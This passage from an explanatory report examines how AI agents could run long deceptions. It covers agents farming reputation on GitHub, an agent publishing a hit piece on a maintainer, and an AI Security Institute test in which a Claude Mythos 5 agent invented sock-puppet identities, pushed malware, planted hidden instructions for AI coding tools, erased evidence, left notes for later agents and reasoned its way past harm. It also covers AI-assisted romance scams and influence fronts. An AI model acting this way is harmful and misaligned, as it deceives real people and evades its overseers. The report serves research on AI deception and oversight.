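The number of people who did the work is also unknown. Automating it could save a lot of money if a full-time team was involved. But if one person did it, working a few hours a week, the main difficulty was waiting, which automation would not remove.

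### Kai Gritun's two weeks

An account called Kai Gritun joined GitHub on February 1, 2026. By the middle of the month it had opened 103 pull requests across 95 repositories, the collections of files that make up software projects. Maintainers had accepted 23 commits, or sets of changes, in 22 of those projects, according to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026). The projects that had accepted or were considering its work included some important ones, such as a software kit from the internet company Cloudflare.

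The GitHub profile did not identify the account as run by an AI agent. Nolan Lawson, who maintains the database PouchDB, found out when the agent emailed him to offer help. It introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent and cited more than six merged pull requests on OpenClaw, a popular program for running personal AI agents. It said it was "happy to start small to prove quality."

The credentials in the email are inconsistent with the other figures. If 22 projects accepted a total of 23 commits, no single project can have accepted more than two. The agent may have exaggerated, or the two counts may cover different things. Lawson could check at least part of the claim because GitHub keeps a public history of merged changes.

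Lawson works for Socket, a company that sells security tools to software developers. Socket called the agent's behavior "reputation farming," meaning that the agent deliberately generated activity to look trustworthy. The agent's code was not malicious and had passed human review, and Socket acknowledged that it had improved open-source projects. But Socket was concerned that an agent could quickly accumulate trust and convert it "into influence or revenue."

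Kai Gritun was more likely trying to make money. The account advertised paid help with setting up OpenClaw, and a list of well-known projects would be good publicity for that business. An agent preparing an attack would also have had little reason to tell Lawson that it was an AI. The case shows that an agent can complete the first part of a building phase, but it is not evidence of a long con.

### MJ Rathbun's attack on a maintainer

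In the same month another OpenClaw agent, MJ Rathbun, tried to shame a maintainer into accepting its work. It had submitted a pull request with a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing charts, and Scott Shambaugh, one of the project's volunteers, closed it. Shambaugh explained in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that matplotlib required a human to be involved in new contributions and that the maintainers had set this task aside to help beginners learn. The maintainers later decided they did not want the change anyway.

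404 Media reported that the agent responded to the rejection with a blog post that named Shambaugh and accused him of "gatekeeping." The agent wrote that his decision was "ego and insecurity, not project protection." It apologized the next day but left the post online. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog.

Both MJ Rathbun and the accounts around Jia Tan put pressure on a volunteer who could keep them out of a project. MJ Rathbun used its own name, so the attack hurt its chances of ever being accepted there. The xz attacker applied the pressure through apparent outsiders, as Claude Mythos 5 did in the 2026 test.

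It is unclear how independently MJ Rathbun acted. Its anonymous operator eventually came forward and called the agent a social experiment, saying they had given it very little guidance and had not read the post before it appeared. In a follow-up post, Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. He noted that the code, the attack and the apology all came within 59 hours of continuous activity, and that the agent had researched and written its long posts too quickly for a person. But nobody could verify the operator's account, and the only available record of the agent's activity was what it had done on GitHub.

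The operator's description, if accurate, is also relevant to whether an agent could keep up a deception for years. The agent started each session with no memory of the last and relied on files for continuity. One file contained a description of its personality, an instruction not to "stand down" when it was right, and an invitation to edit the file as it learned who it was. The operator did not know when some of the combative lines had appeared. An agent that rewrites its own instructions might lose a long-term plan, or it might use the same files to preserve one.

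The operator also switched among models from several companies so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. This did not require a sophisticated attacker, and it would make a long con harder for any one company to recognize from its own records.

### Does automation shorten the building phase?

Socket argued that the time it takes to earn trust gives projects some protection against attackers, and that agents could remove that protection. Jia Tan took 14 months to get commit access. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) reports that Jia Tan wrote more than 500 patches for several GitHub projects, not only xz. Kai Gritun had code in 22 projects after about two weeks.

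| | Jia Tan | Kai Gritun |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 months to commit access, nearly 28 to the backdoor | About two weeks |
| Work | More than 500 patches, with the main effort at xz | 103 pull requests, leading to 23 accepted commits |
| Relationship with maintainers | Long private collaboration with Collin | At most two accepted commits in any project |
| Authority gained | Commit access and the right to publish xz releases | None reported |

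The comparison weakens Socket's claim considerably. A maintainer who merges a pull request usually approves only that change. They will still review the contributor's next one, and maintainers of other projects need not give the contributor any credit for the merge. Twenty-three small merges in 22 projects are therefore not equivalent to commit access in one. A score that counted only merged changes would miss this difference.

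Jia Tan gained authority through a relationship with one overworked maintainer, Collin, who discussed designs with Jia Tan, sometimes argued about them and gradually came to depend on the help. An agent can write patches faster than a person, but a maintainer may still want to know a contributor for a year before sharing control. An agent that sent hundreds of patches to shorten that wait would probably attract attention and give the maintainer more work.

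Even if automation did not shorten the time needed to build a reputation, it could help a patient attacker by making it easier to try many projects at once. Suppose a two-year effort has a 2 percent chance of gaining commit access at any one small project. A single attempt would hardly be worth two years of a skilled programmer's time, but a hundred independent attempts would have an 87 percent chance of at least one success (1 minus 0.98 to the power of 100). The attempts would not be fully independent, since discovering one false contributor could lead investigators to the others.

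Agents could also make more valuable contributions than routine patches. Axios reports that an agent built by the security company Aisle found three security flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. An agent that privately reported such flaws, with working fixes, would give a maintainer good reason to trust it.

But many maintainers are becoming less welcoming. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Axios that popular projects used to get two or three bug reports a week and that some now receive hundreds at once. Each report can take two to eight hours of unpaid work. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, stopped paying rewards for security reports after estimating that fewer than 5 percent of those he received in 2025 were legitimate. According to GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*, AI agents wrote a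 large share of the roughly 150 pull requests open in May at AutoGPT, another open-source agent project.

This flood of bad AI reports could make a long con harder or easier. Maintainers who have wasted hours on them may stop accepting strangers' work. But an exhausted volunteer may be especially grateful for one competent helper, as Collin was, and an attacker would no longer need sock puppets to put pressure on the maintainer.

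### Borrowing someone else's reputation

An agent can also skip building a reputation by using an account that people already trust. According to AI Beat (2026), an agent began working through the Fedora account of Nathan Giovannini, an established contributor, in April 2026 and continued for about seven weeks. Giovannini said that someone had stolen his credentials. LWN's *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* reports that several other projects accepted some of the agent's pull requests.

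The most serious failure was in Anaconda, the program that installs Fedora. The agent submitted an incorrect fix, and when a maintainer objected, it kept replying with plausible arguments until the maintainer gave in. The Anaconda team later reversed the change, but two related changes had already been released, according to It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc*.

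This incident supports Socket's warning more strongly than Kai Gritun's record does, because bad code reached users within weeks. But the code got through because of an existing reputation and a maintainer's fatigue, and there is no public evidence that anyone intended it to do harm. The agent was also easy to notice, because it assigned Giovannini dozens of bugs that he had no authority to fix and closed others with explanations that only repeated the complaint. Another contributor noticed the strange activity and raised the alarm.

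## The 2026 test in which an AI agent invented people to pressure a software maintainer

In July 2026, during a test at the AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 sent malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub and invented people to support it. AISI is a UK government body that examines new AI models for dangerous abilities. The agent that used the stolen Fedora account also caused trouble, but there is no public evidence that it was trying to plant harmful code.

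### How the institute set up the test

The institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practicing attacks. It ran seven models on them a total of 122 times, including 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent had to break into three connected networks and retrieve a "flag," a protected piece of data.

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute left internet access on so that the agents could download tools. It also switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking, to measure the most the models could do. Both choices were common in such tests. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but set no clear rules for using the internet, as OpenAI (2026) explained in its account of the test.

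Some of the instructions also mistakenly put a network on the intended route to the flag off limits. In seven of ten Mythos 5 runs with this error, the agent tried to attack the forbidden network anyway, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The error left the agent with no permitted solution, which gave it a reason to look for others. But the agent also went beyond the test in some runs where its instructions were good enough to solve the task properly.

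The institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. Most of the 19 were part of one Mythos 5 agent's long effort to get its code into the GitHub project.

Anthropic later examined the other eight Mythos 5 runs. XenoSpectrum reports that in six of them, the agent repeatedly guessed at the password of the computer used for the evaluation. Mythos 5 also published a fake payment page to spread malware and attempted to sign in to GitHub as a real developer. Nobody has confirmed that any of these attempts succeeded.

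### The attack on the maintainer

The agent behind the main attack first tried methods that the rules allowed, but they failed. It then noticed that a machine in the test network was contacting GitHub, and concluded that it could plant malware in a GitHub project and wait for the machine to download it. It searched for a suitable project and chose one whose developers had nothing to do with the test. It never properly established that the test network used their software.

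The agent researched the project's maintainers, created GitHub accounts under false names and submitted a pull request containing hidden malware. It also emailed the maintainers, posing as a human user. It planted hidden instructions that might make any AI coding tools the maintainers used run its code.

A member of the public became suspicious, opened some of the agent's code in an isolated environment and warned the maintainers that it was malicious. The agent then rewrote the history of its changes to remove the evidence. It described the malicious part as an "honest mistake" and pretended to correct it while trying to add it again. It used another false identity to email the maintainers in support of the change and endorse it on GitHub. The agent timed its endorsements to look like independent feedback, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*,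 which cites the institute's technical report. It also considered adopting a new identity.

A human maintainer refused the code. The agent was still pressing for approval when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, which ended the run.

Accounts differ on when the sock puppets appeared. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), summarizing Anthropic's account, mentions one that the agent created after the warning. The Record describes fake endorsements before and after the warning. In both accounts, the agent responded to being exposed by inventing more support.

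### How it compares with a long con

The endorsements served much the same purpose as the complaints that helped Jia Tan gain control of xz Utils. Nobody had told the agent to invent supporters, and UK AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic called the deception "a severe form of dishonesty" and said it had never seen a model use this kind of social engineering against real people in earlier incidents or its own tests.

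But the agent spent almost no time building trust. Jia Tan sent useful patches for more than two years before adding a backdoor. The Mythos 5 agent offered the project malware within days, and the published accounts mention no useful work before that. The accounts that supported it were new and had no track record, so the maintainers had little reason to trust them.

The agent also had no reason to be patient. All the unsanctioned activity took place between July 25 and July 28, and each agent was trying to retrieve a flag before its run ended, so spending a year earning a maintainer's trust would have been useless. The case is good evidence that an agent can invent supporting identities on its own initiative, but it provides little evidence of what an agent would do with a goal that rewarded waiting.

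Outside experts disagreed about how much to blame the model. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. She thought talk of AI "going rogue" could hide the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, which studies scheming, was more worried that agents from several developers kept choosing methods their operators had not authorized.

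Mitchell's point explains why the agent was looking for something to attack. It explains the false identities less convincingly, since the institute had asked the agent to break into a simulated network, not to lie to strangers.

### Notes left for later agents

One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. The institute had isolated the runs from one another, but every agent could reach GitHub.

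The Record reports that one agent wrote rules of engagement for the others in a shared repository. It asked them to share any solutions and advised them on how to avoid hitting GitHub's request limit.

Agents from different companies also cooperated. GPT-5.6 Sol found a GitHub credential that another developer's agent had left in public, and used it to investigate whether a machine in the test network was checking GitHub for updates. OpenAI does not name the other developer, but it was almost certainly Anthropic, because Mythos 5 took all the other unsanctioned actions. GPT-5.6 Sol's second unsanctioned action was to make a server containing attack code reachable from the internet, but the setup did not work.

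Notes like these could help an agent that starts each session without memory, as MJ Rathbun did. An agent that inherits working accounts from an earlier run does not have to start again, and it could also inherit any good reputation those accounts had built up.

But the later agents got their goal from the institute, which had given each of them the same task, and the notes only made that task easier. An agent with a different task might have ignored the notes. To keep a secret plan going for years, a misaligned agent would have to pass on the plan itself and persuade its successors to adopt it.

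A separate incident at OpenAI came somewhat closer to this. OpenAI researchers said that agents involved in a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had used an internal software store as a message board. According to Scientific American, the agents shared credentials, methods of attack and assignments there over several weeks. OpenAI rebuilt the system and deleted the board, but the agents created another by a different method and resumed collaborating. Their collaboration still lasted only weeks, far less than the two decades the BVD spent running its Maoist party.

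### How the institute found out

On the morning of July 28, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff soon found the malicious pull request. They stopped all related runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert. They then reviewed all 122 runs, which contained more than 212,000 messages, and began searching older tests for similar behavior.

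The institute also told GitHub, which helped it remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that several cases had come close and that avoiding harm had depended on people being vigilant.

The alert came from general security monitoring, because nobody had set up a system to watch the agents as they worked. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American, "You just don't test without monitoring." Internet access was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time but no longer is, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

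The institute noticed unusual traffic but did not detect the lies. On GitHub, the member of the public who opened the code independently checked what the agent and its invented supporters had said. The check worked because the code was already malicious. If the agent had still been building trust, the same person would have found only a harmless patch.

### The replay experiments

On October 23, 2026, the institute and Anthropic each published an investigation into why Mythos 5 behaved this way. Both replayed parts of the incident with simulated tools, so the model could not reach the internet.

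Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 at different points in the original run. When restarted from early points, the model began the attack in 83 percent of replays. That fell to 13 percent when Anthropic inserted a remark about possible harm to real people into the model's earlier reasoning. Similar information made little difference once the attack was under way. When restarted in the middle of the attack or later, Mythos 5 stopped by itself in only 2 percent of replays, and in 5 percent when the edited record showed that it was dealing with real developers. Bot Mutiny says Anthropic suggested a kind of "momentum" to explain this.

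The institute's researchers focused on an attack already in progress. When a long task produces more text than a model can handle, the model writes a summary and continues from that. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious pull request. They removed misleading words such as "personas" and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then either let the model continue the task or asked it direct questions about the maintainer.

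With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly that the attack was outside the rules and would harm a real person. But when it continued with the task instead of answering, it kept attacking in all 25 runs, even with all 16 clarifications. The researchers counted preparing an attack as attacking, and in some runs no malicious code reached the simulated maintainer.

They also added a section to the summary that said the maintainer was out of scope and told the model not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which is alarming, but the explicit order stopped most of the attacks, whereas facts about the victim had stopped none. If this holds more widely, such orders are a weak safeguard, because somebody has to foresee the harm and forbid it.

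Other models besides Mythos 5 also gave answers that conflicted with their actions. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, if asked, they answered that the attack would hurt real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the conflict was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

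### Did the agent believe its targets were real?

During the original run, Mythos 5 described the people it was attacking as simulated characters in the exercise. If it sincerely believed this, its conduct was very different from knowingly deceiving a real person. The belief would not have been absurd, since cyber exercises can include simulated people and websites.

But the model's reasons for it were poor. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it often pointed out that the project contained a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant, and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent or a planted target. Many human programmers use such assistants. It noted that the project matched the theme of the exercise, although it had found the project by searching for that theme. It also argued that the maintainer must be part of the exercise because a proper exercise would never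 require an attack on an uninvolved person, which assumes that the attack was part of the exercise. Sometimes it treated dates in 2026 as a sign that the environment was artificial.

Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random mistakes would sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 also gave more invalid reasons than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability is an unlikely explanation.

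As its attack went on, Mythos 5 became more likely to say the maintainer was simulated. The researchers asked another AI model whether anything Mythos 5 had seen in the meantime justified this change. In 18 of 25 runs, the new evidence counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise, and it supported a link in only one.

The researchers call this "motivated reasoning," meaning that the model tended to reach whatever conclusion would let it finish the task acceptably. They suspect that training favored models that reasoned this way, but they didn't have enough information about Anthropic's training to confirm it.

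Two other pieces of evidence are weaker than they look. The agent hid what it had done when someone caught it, which might suggest that it knew its target was real, but an agent playing a game would also have to fool a simulated reviewer to win. The Record also reports that the smaller model that summarizes Mythos 5's reasoning once refused to continue, saying it would not help with social engineering. The institute thought this supported the view that the main model's reasoning was deceptive. However, a refusal shows only that the summarizing model recognized a harmful plan, not what Mythos 5 believed about its target, and such refusals appeared in 15 to 45 percent of transcripts in the October replays, depending on the model.

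Mythos 5 may not have had a settled belief. Many of the models that attacked in the institute's replays never mentioned possible harm in their reasoning. Mythos 5 could answer correctly when asked, but the question often seems not to have affected what it did while working. That would also explain why Anthropic's edit was so effective early on, since it put the thought of harm into the model's reasoning before the attack began.

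This kind of reasoning could make a deception harder to detect than an ordinary lie. A human double agent knows the truth and has to hide it, but if a model's private reasoning repeats the false justification, reading it will reveal no secret. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's own monitoring systems would probably have missed a separate Mythos 5 incident for this reason. The model's behavior was more excusable in that case because, as Anthropic explained in September, its instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access.

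### Why newer models attacked less

The institute's researchers built 100 simulated hacking challenges and gave them to eight models to find out whether the July incident was a fluke. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. When a model held back, they examined its reasoning to see why.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason the model gave for holding back |
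|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the rules or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the rules or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the rules or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the rules or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the rules or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

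GPT-5.5 never attempted a delivery, mainly because it expected the attack to be difficult, so it might behave worse where attacking was easier. The rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low because it usually ran out of room for text before the test ended. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it is hard to say how it would behave on the real internet.

In Anthropic's replays, its newer models, including Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, began the attack between 0 and 13 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for Mythos 5. However, these models were continuing from another model's record and might have made different choices in a run they had started themselves.

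According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement. The institute says the newer models may instead have behaved well because they suspected a test. In the institute's 100 challenges, Mythos 5 suggested in only 2 percent of runs that someone might be testing its alignment. Anthropic's newer models did so much more often. When the researchers later asked what the exercise was for, Mythos 5 identified it as an alignment test 45 percent of the time, also less often than the newer models.

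Both explanations could be partly right, and the published results cannot separate them, because the Anthropic models that attacked least were also more likely to notice the test. The newer models' stated reasons do not settle it either, since a model could write that an attack was out of scope because it cared about the rules or because it thought someone was checking.

A fairer comparison would need tests that the newer models could not recognize, or records of what they do in ordinary use. The institute is sharing its transcripts with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for independent review.

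## AI used by people to run false relationships and front organizations

The Mythos 5 agent had only a few days to reach its goal, so it gained nothing by earning trust first. People who run long deceptions can plan for weeks or years. Some of them, including criminals who fake romances and propagandists who run front organizations, now give part of the work to AI.

### Romance-baiting fraud

In romance-baiting, a scammer poses as a romantic partner or friend, builds affection through weeks or months of text messages, and then steers the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Criminal syndicates run much of this fraud from compounds in Southeast Asia, where many workers were trafficked. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with five victims and 145 people who had worked in these operations. Most of the workers were low-level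 scammers, but 30 held more senior roles, such as compound manager, money launderer or AI specialist.

The fraud has three stages. In the "hook," workers message strangers and look for people who have money and seem lonely or trusting. They drop anyone who keeps doubting them, so the people who reach the later stages are the least likely to check. In the "line," workers follow a playbook to become part of the victim's daily life. One survivor had to pose as a successful woman in the beauty industry, because most men would not ask for details about it. In the "sinker," senior staff take over and persuade the victim to invest. They often let the victim withdraw a small profit first, which serves the same purpose as chicken feed in espionage.

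In one division of a scam syndicate in Myanmar, 87 percent of the roughly 300 staff worked on contacting victims and building their trust. Their work consisted mainly of scripted text, which a language model can produce. The other 13 percent ran the investment sites and laundered the money, and the syndicate could not have stolen anything without them.

From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues also asked insiders about AI, and all 34 they interviewed in that period said that ChatGPT was part of their daily work. Workers used it to polish and translate their messages and to draft replies from a victim's chat history. A person still copied and pasted the text. Some syndicates were testing whether one worker could handle several AI-assisted conversations at once, but nobody reported an AI running the whole line stage alone. The main obstacle was that AI still cost more than trafficked workers.

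OpenAI has found such scams on its own service, including one it named Operation "Date Bait" in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).

### A week of conversation with an AI

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether an AI could build trust by itself. Their 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community, each chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers thought both partners were human, but one was an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. The other was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods. Both partners kept the conversation platonic and followed a seven-day agenda based on real scam playbooks.

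The agent's software delayed replies and added small typing errors to make the agent seem human. Each morning it gave the model a backstory, the day's agenda, summaries of the previous days and the last 20 messages. The agent MJ Rathbun also relied on saved text, but in this experiment the researchers wrote the plan.

The volunteers trusted the AI more than the human. They gave it a higher overall score, averaged from several standard questionnaires, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004). The AI also scored higher on reliability, but by a small enough margin that chance could explain it (p = 0.076). Volunteers sent the AI 70 to 80 percent of their messages, and one called its companionship "almost addictive."

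The human partners were briefly trained novices who took part as one of their regular work duties, whereas a real scammer may have months of practice and face violence for missing a quota. The experiment therefore shows that an AI could outperform novices, but not that it could outperform professionals.

Some volunteers briefly suspected the AI. One asked the agent whether it was using AI to answer her, and believed it when it said it was typing between work projects. The agent also forgot a volunteer's name and introduced itself twice, but recovered by apologizing for being forgetful. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one.

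Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. But guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, so the conversations must have contained real clues. The volunteers either missed them or explained them away, as SOE did with its agents' missing security checks.

Asking the agent whether it was an AI would not have revealed the deception. The researchers gave the same instructions to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, then asked each model five direct questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. No model admitted to being an AI.

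### What a harmless request can show

On the seventh day each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless phone app. The AI persuaded 46 percent of the 22 volunteers (ten people) and the human 18 percent (four people). In an exact test for paired yes-or-no answers, this difference would be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level only if all four people who installed the human's app had also installed the AI's. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle game, so some volunteers may simply have preferred the productivity app.

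The request still tested whether volunteers would act on a new friend's advice, which a questionnaire could not do. Real scammers make a similar request when they ask a victim to install a fake investment platform.

But installing an app takes a few minutes, and the user can delete it. A person about to move their savings has much more reason to hesitate, or to ask a relative or a bank. The volunteers also knew they were in a university study, so they could reasonably assume that nobody would harm them. The 46 percent is therefore not an estimate of how many people would lose money to an AI, as Gressel and colleagues acknowledge. Even the AI's lead over the human might disappear when savings are at stake, because the scammer would have to overcome serious resistance, which the experiment did not test.

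However, real scammers have months instead of a week, and they choose victims who are lonely and trusting. University volunteers are probably harder to fool than the people a syndicate would select.

*Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) overstates this result by calling it "direct empirical evidence that generative AI already outperforms human operators." The experiment had 22 volunteers and no real scammers. Two other studies cannot settle whether AI outperforms human operators because neither tried to deceive real people. In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026), one model played the scammer and another the victim. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) tested whether models would run a marketplace scam that takes payment in advance, but it had no human buyers.

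### Why the filters found nothing

Gressel and colleagues also tested three filters that AI companies offer developers for catching harmful text. They used an AI to write 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations, as well as some other kinds of scam for comparison. Experts in romance-baiting scams checked the 250 conversations for realism.

| Filter | Tax scams flagged | Online-shopping scams flagged | Romance-baiting flagged |
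|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Guard 3 | 97.6% | 75.6% | 2.0% |
| OpenAI's Moderation API | 0% | 0% | 18.8% |
| Google's Perspective API | 0% | 0% | 1.6% |

The 18.8 percent for OpenAI's filter overstates its performance, because the researchers found that every romance-baiting flag was a mistake. In one case, the filter classified a friendly joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment. The researchers therefore reported a detection rate of zero for all three filters.

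The OpenAI and Google filters mainly check for toxic language, so their failure is unsurprising. Llama Guard's results are more informative because it caught most of the scams that contained threats or suspicious payments. The romance-baiting conversations covered only the hook and line stages and ended before anyone took the victim's money, so a filter that checks one message at a time had nothing to flag.

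### The Social Research Center

Romance scammers can work with invented people alone, but a front organization may also need real ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, describes a Russian group that used ChatGPT while running a research center in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the center, called the Social Research Center, claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and the region's relations with India.

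The center's supposed leader, Mia Clark, did not exist. Lautman (2026) explains in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the Russians used her name to hire researchers, pay their salaries and direct their work. The center published more than 60 articles, many of them original research. OpenAI concluded that the staff apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Like the criminals who sold ANOM phones, they could sincerely vouch for the organization.

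OpenAI inferred that the group controlled the center because its members had used ChatGPT to write reports that discussed wage scales and hiring and firing decisions. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) quotes the company calling this the most complex front identity it had disrupted in two and a half years.

People did most of the work. The local staff wrote much of what the center published, and the Russians used ChatGPT mainly to report to their superiors. They also used it to translate, edit, and produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, but NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that making fakes with AI was a minority of the workload. OpenAI compared the center to a 2020 Russian operation that posed as an independent news outlet, so a front of this kind does not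 require modern AI.

#### How far the campaign reached

The group achieved its widest reach by posing as a regional education authority in Peru and telling schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet reported that one school had held such an event. After a Polish news report on the event, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning the entry of people who professed support for Bandera.

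The group also spread a fake recording in Bolivia during anti-government protests. In it, a supposed water company employee said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied the rumor, which suggests that officials took it seriously but does not show how many people believed it.

OpenAI rated the operation 5 on a six-point scale of impact, on which few campaigns score above 2. The group's own reports are less reliable, because OpenAI found that members exaggerated their successes to their superiors and took credit for events they had not caused. The Abwehr's officers had a similar reason to exaggerate how good their agents were.

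The center's contribution is less clear. CyberScoop describes it as a means of planting propaganda in news reports, but the Peruvian events and the Bolivian recording did not depend on it. The center may still have been getting established when OpenAI banned the accounts. But it may already have been useful, since its staff interviewed experts and could have gathered information for the Russians without publishing anything false. Lautman notes that the group may have had links to Politology, a Russian influence network, but OpenAI could not establish who was behind it.

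An earlier front was much easier to expose than the Social Research Center. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. The institute's website listed at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. None of them had heard of the institute, according to the council's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. A reader could have discovered this by emailing one of them. Someone who emailed a researcher at the Social Research Center would have reached a real person who believed the job was genuine.

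### Seven invented journalists

The Iranian operation in OpenAI's October report used seven invented journalists to pitch articles, mainly about the US-Iran war, to small and medium-sized publications. The operation had no staff who could vouch for it. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles published or republished under the journalists' names in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. OpenAI thought the activity resembled a for-hire campaign run by a company.

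ChatGPT mattered more here than in the Russian operation. The operators used it to improve long articles, prepare pitches to editors and write social media comments. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped them produce writing that seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thought a similar Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years ago.

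The articles also did better than the comments, which drew few likes or replies. The Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, published at least 21 articles by four of the false authors. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, although that does not show how many people read the articles. One of the false authors posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site, but this did not imply endorsement, because anyone can sign up and staff do not review posts in advance.

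OpenAI rated this operation 4, one level below the Russian one. A false journalist took less effort to set up than a research center because an editor could accept an article without meeting its author.

### What people and AI each supplied

| Deception | What people supplied | What AI supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Romance-baiting syndicates | Playbooks, compounds, investment sites and the final theft | Translation, polishing and draft replies |
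| The week-long experiment | The goal, backstory and daily agenda | Nearly constant conversation |
| Social Research Center | The aim, wages, supervision and much of the research | Reports to superiors, editing and some forged material |
| Iranian journalists | The aim and the false identities | Better articles, pitches and comments |

AI supplied text and, in the experiment, steady attention. That attention is hard for a human team to sustain, since someone has to remember what the target said and seem interested every day. The experiment's human partners had trouble competing with an AI that was always ready to talk.

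People supplied the purpose, the money and any premises the deception needed. The syndicates had buildings, and managers who secured protection from local authorities. The Russians needed a way to pay researchers, who would presumably have left if their wages had stopped. These cases don't show whether an AI could supply these things itself.

OpenAI may also have underestimated how much of the work AI did in the Russian and Iranian cases, because it can see how people use its own models but not a competitor's. It saw the Russian operation unusually well only because the group's members had used ChatGPT for their internal reports, a shortcut that Linvill observed helped to get them caught.

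The AI in the experiment worked more independently than the AI in the other cases, but it did not have to decide when to exploit the trust it had built, because the researchers had scheduled the request for the seventh day.

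## What current tests of AI deception over many steps measure

Unlike the week-long romance-baiting experiment, most tests of AI deception consist of one prompt and one answer, so trust has no time to develop. Some newer tests follow a model through a long project or several sessions, and each covers a different part of what a long con requires.

### LH-Deception

*LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated a consultant working for a manager. One AI model, the performer, completed 14 linked tasks for a startup, beginning with market estimates and user research and ending with a launch plan. Each task built on the earlier ones, so an invented figure could cause problems in later tasks.

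A second model acted as supervisor. After each attempt, it gave feedback and updated scores for its trust in the performer, its satisfaction with the work and its comfort with the relationship. Each score started at 0 and could range from -1 to 1. The performer moved on when the satisfaction score was high enough or after three attempts.

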